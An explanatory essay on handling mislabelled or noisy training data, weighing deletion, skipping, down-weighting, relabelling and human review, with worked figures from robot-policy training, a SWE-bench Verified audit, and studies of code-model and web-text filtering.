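Let p be the probability that a flagged example is bad, B the cost of training on a bad example and G the cost of losing a good one. Keeping the example has an expected cost of pB and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)G, so deletion is better if

p > G / (G + B)

If a wrong label does four times as much harm (B = 4) as the loss of an ordinary photograph (G = 1), deleting the photograph is better than keeping it once p exceeds 20 per cent. For a rare photograph worth ten ordinary ones, p would have to exceed 71 per cent. Having a person check the label is best when the check costs less than the expected harm of either keeping or deleting the photograph. For an ordinary photograph and a cost of 0.5 per check, this holds when p is between 12.5 and 50 per cent. Without a check, it is better to keep the photograph below that range and delete it above.

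Deletion and human checks are not the only options:

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Most flags are right and similar sound examples remain | Rare correct examples disappear |
| Skip for one batch | The loss on an example fluctuates | An example that always exceeds the cut-off never contributes |
| Down-weight | Rare correct examples are the main concern | Wrong labels keep some influence |
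| Relabel | The input is intact and its class is clear | A correct label becomes a wrong one |
| Send to a person | Mistakes are costly and flags are few | Checks take time, and people make errors too |

The simplified model of training suggests why down-weighting can protect rare examples. Training still fits a photograph that resembles no other at a tenth of the usual weight, but takes ten times as many steps. A cat labelled "truck" among many correctly labelled cats has even less effect than it would at full weight.

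False alarms do more harm when flagged data is relabelled than when it is deleted. If a network mistakes the fox at night for a cat, deletion removes a correct label, but relabelling with the network's own prediction replaces it with a wrong one. In the retinal study, the researchers avoided this problem by restoring labels they already knew to be correct, so their results are the best that relabelling could have achieved with those flags.

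### Skipping an example for one batch

A program can also leave a high-loss example out of one update without judging it for good. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes this in the training of a control policy for robots, with up to 96 of them sharing one policy. At an early stage, human operators watched the robots and took over when one needed correction, and the policy learned from the operators' actions. About 5 to 10 per cent of the samples formed a tail with high losses. The program skipped a sample if its loss exceeded

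cut-off = the larger of a chosen quantile of the batch's losses and a fixed minimum

Suppose the program skips samples whose loss is above both the 95th percentile and a minimum of 0.5, and each batch has 100 samples. If the 95th percentile is 0.8 early in training, the program skips the five samples above it. If the percentile later falls to 0.2, the cut-off is 0.5 and the program may skip nothing. Without the minimum, it would keep discarding five samples per batch however well the policy fitted them. A weakness of the rule is that it still skips only about five samples when 30 are bad.

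Skipped samples stay in the dataset and can contribute to later updates. This is sensible here because the loss is partly random. The program mixes a different amount of noise into a recorded action each time and trains the policy to predict how to remove it, so the same sample can be above the cut-off in one batch and below it in a later one.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* warns that a high loss does not by itself prove a recorded human action wrong. Operators took over when the policy was doing badly, so a good correction is likely to be one the policy didn't predict, and should often have a high loss at this stage. The filter may therefore remove some of the most useful corrections.

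The researchers also discarded the first few samples after each takeover, regardless of their loss. These samples were a probable source of bad actions because an operator may hesitate or move abruptly when taking over. The final policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of trials on five tasks, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the loss filter because they reflect the whole system, including later training on the robots' own successes.

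### Using failures to choose what people check

An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, offers an analogy from evaluation. The test has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

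They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description omitted. The remaining flaws were of other kinds.

Repeated failure was thus a good reason to inspect a problem but a poor reason to delete it, because the reviewers found no serious flaw in 56 of the 138, and these may be among the most demanding problems in the test. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it doesn't show how much more common flaws were among them than among the other 362.

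A model's success on a problem also did not prove that the problem was sound. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that the audit had judged almost impossible. OpenAI found signs that models had seen problems or solutions in training, so such a success is comparable to a low loss on a memorised wrong label.

Three experts had reviewed each problem when OpenAI selected the 500 from a larger set in 2024, and they had missed these flaws. In February 2026 the company recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in that test are also broken. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the best models had reached 80.3 per cent on the public version of SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of those tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third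 of the broken ones, and a search limited to its failures would have missed the broken tasks it passed.

### Does filtering improve the final model?

A filter can find many errors and still not be worth using. In MANTRA, Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that drops the flagged examples. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how much a generated code summary overlaps with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

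| Model | No noise, ordinary | No noise, filtered | 15% noise, ordinary | 15% noise, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.24 | 18.30 | 17.69 | 18.14 |
| CodeT5+ | 17.71 | 17.51 | 16.86 | 17.77 |
| CodeLlama | 14.82 | 12.35 | 11.45 | 11.24 |
| StarCoder2 | 14.66 | 14.46 | 13.60 | 14.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10.94 | 12.01 | 2.66 | 9.51 |

Filtering prevented a collapse in Qwen2.5-Coder but made CodeLlama worse at every noise level, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that filtering improves all models on both tasks is too strong. The harm to CodeLlama is unexpected because it was the only one of the three larger models whose losses formed two clear groups on this task. Easy separation of noisy from clean examples therefore didn't guarantee that removing the noisy ones would help.

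In classifying code changes with 15 per cent noise, filtering raised F1 by 0.1 to 9.6 points. For StarCoder2, filtering lowered F1 by 4.3 points without noise and by 7.1 points with 5 per cent noise. The test set had only 88 code changes, so a few answers could shift F1 by several points in either direction.

Some useful filters remove data with a low loss. In *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) exclude individual tokens from the loss and keep the rest of the answer. They drop a token if it receives very little attention from the original model, if it seems unrelated to the task, or if the original model already gives it a probability above 95 per cent. The last rule drops tokens with a loss below about 0.05 nats, which are the least likely to trigger a loss alarm.

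Average accuracy over ten combinations of model and training method rose from 37.1 to 45.7 per cent in mathematics and from 30.4 to 37.1 per cent in medicine. In a smaller comparison, the rule against predictable tokens alone raised the average from 30.7 to 34.5 per cent, more than either of the other two rules alone. All three together raised it to 40.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues consider predictable tokens useless because the model has nothing to learn from them. But such tokens have small gradients, so it isn't obvious why dropping them helps this much.

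For training from scratch on web text, loss may not be the best score. Perplexity filters train a small reference model and discard documents with an unusually high or low loss. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole collection. It computes the average logarithm and the standard deviation of these frequencies for each document, then discards documents far from the median on either measure. Both measures ignore word order, so shuffling a document's tokens would not change its scores.

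They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the half of the data that each filter kept, or on a random half. The table gives accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | Average over 20 tests | Symbolic problems only | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 13.22 | None |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU hours |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 0.25 hours |

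Both filters improved average performance but harmed performance on symbolic problems, such as mathematics, and the perplexity filter did more harm. Seo and colleagues suggest that filtering removes small but valuable portions of mathematics and code. Their own filter also treats a rare language as noise. When they added Chinese text equal to 1 per cent of the English text, the filter flagged nearly all of the Chinese as outliers, but above 20 per cent it flagged Chinese no more often than random selection would. Whether to keep a little Chinese depends on the model's purpose, which neither filter's score measures.

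Repairing a model after training may work better than filtering its data beforehand. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (Gou, Yang et al., 2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about images, using 100,000 examples in which a language model had replaced half of the answers with wrong ones, and then compared ways to limit the damage. The table gives average scores on 11 tests for a model based on Llama-3.1-8B.

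| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean data | 61.65 |
| Corrupted data, no defence | 49.13 |
| Co-teaching (keeps low losses during training) | 47.97 |
| Further training on examples with low perplexity | 54.69 |
| Further training on examples the model judges correct | 60.17 |

Selecting examples with a low loss during training did slightly worse than no defence. Two similar methods scored 46.21 and 47.00. The most successful approach was to train the model on everything, ask it whether each answer in the dataset was correct, and train it further on the examples it rated most likely to be right. When this method selected a quarter of the clean examples, over 90 per cent of what it selected was clean, compared with less than 70 per cent when perplexity was used to select examples. Training on wrong answers lowers their perplexity, so perplexity becomes less useful as corruption increases.

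Models trained on the full corrupted dataset and then on the selected examples did better than models trained only on the selected examples. Gou and colleagues conclude that the corruption did largely superficial damage. With 60 per cent of the answers corrupted, they raised a model's score from 39.1 to 57.1 by disabling only 1.4 per cent of its parameters.

The method depends on a model that can judge answers. A model with 0.5 billion parameters recovered its performance only after further training on answers already known to be correct. All the errors were wrong answers about images, generated by a single language model, so a backdoor might survive the method.
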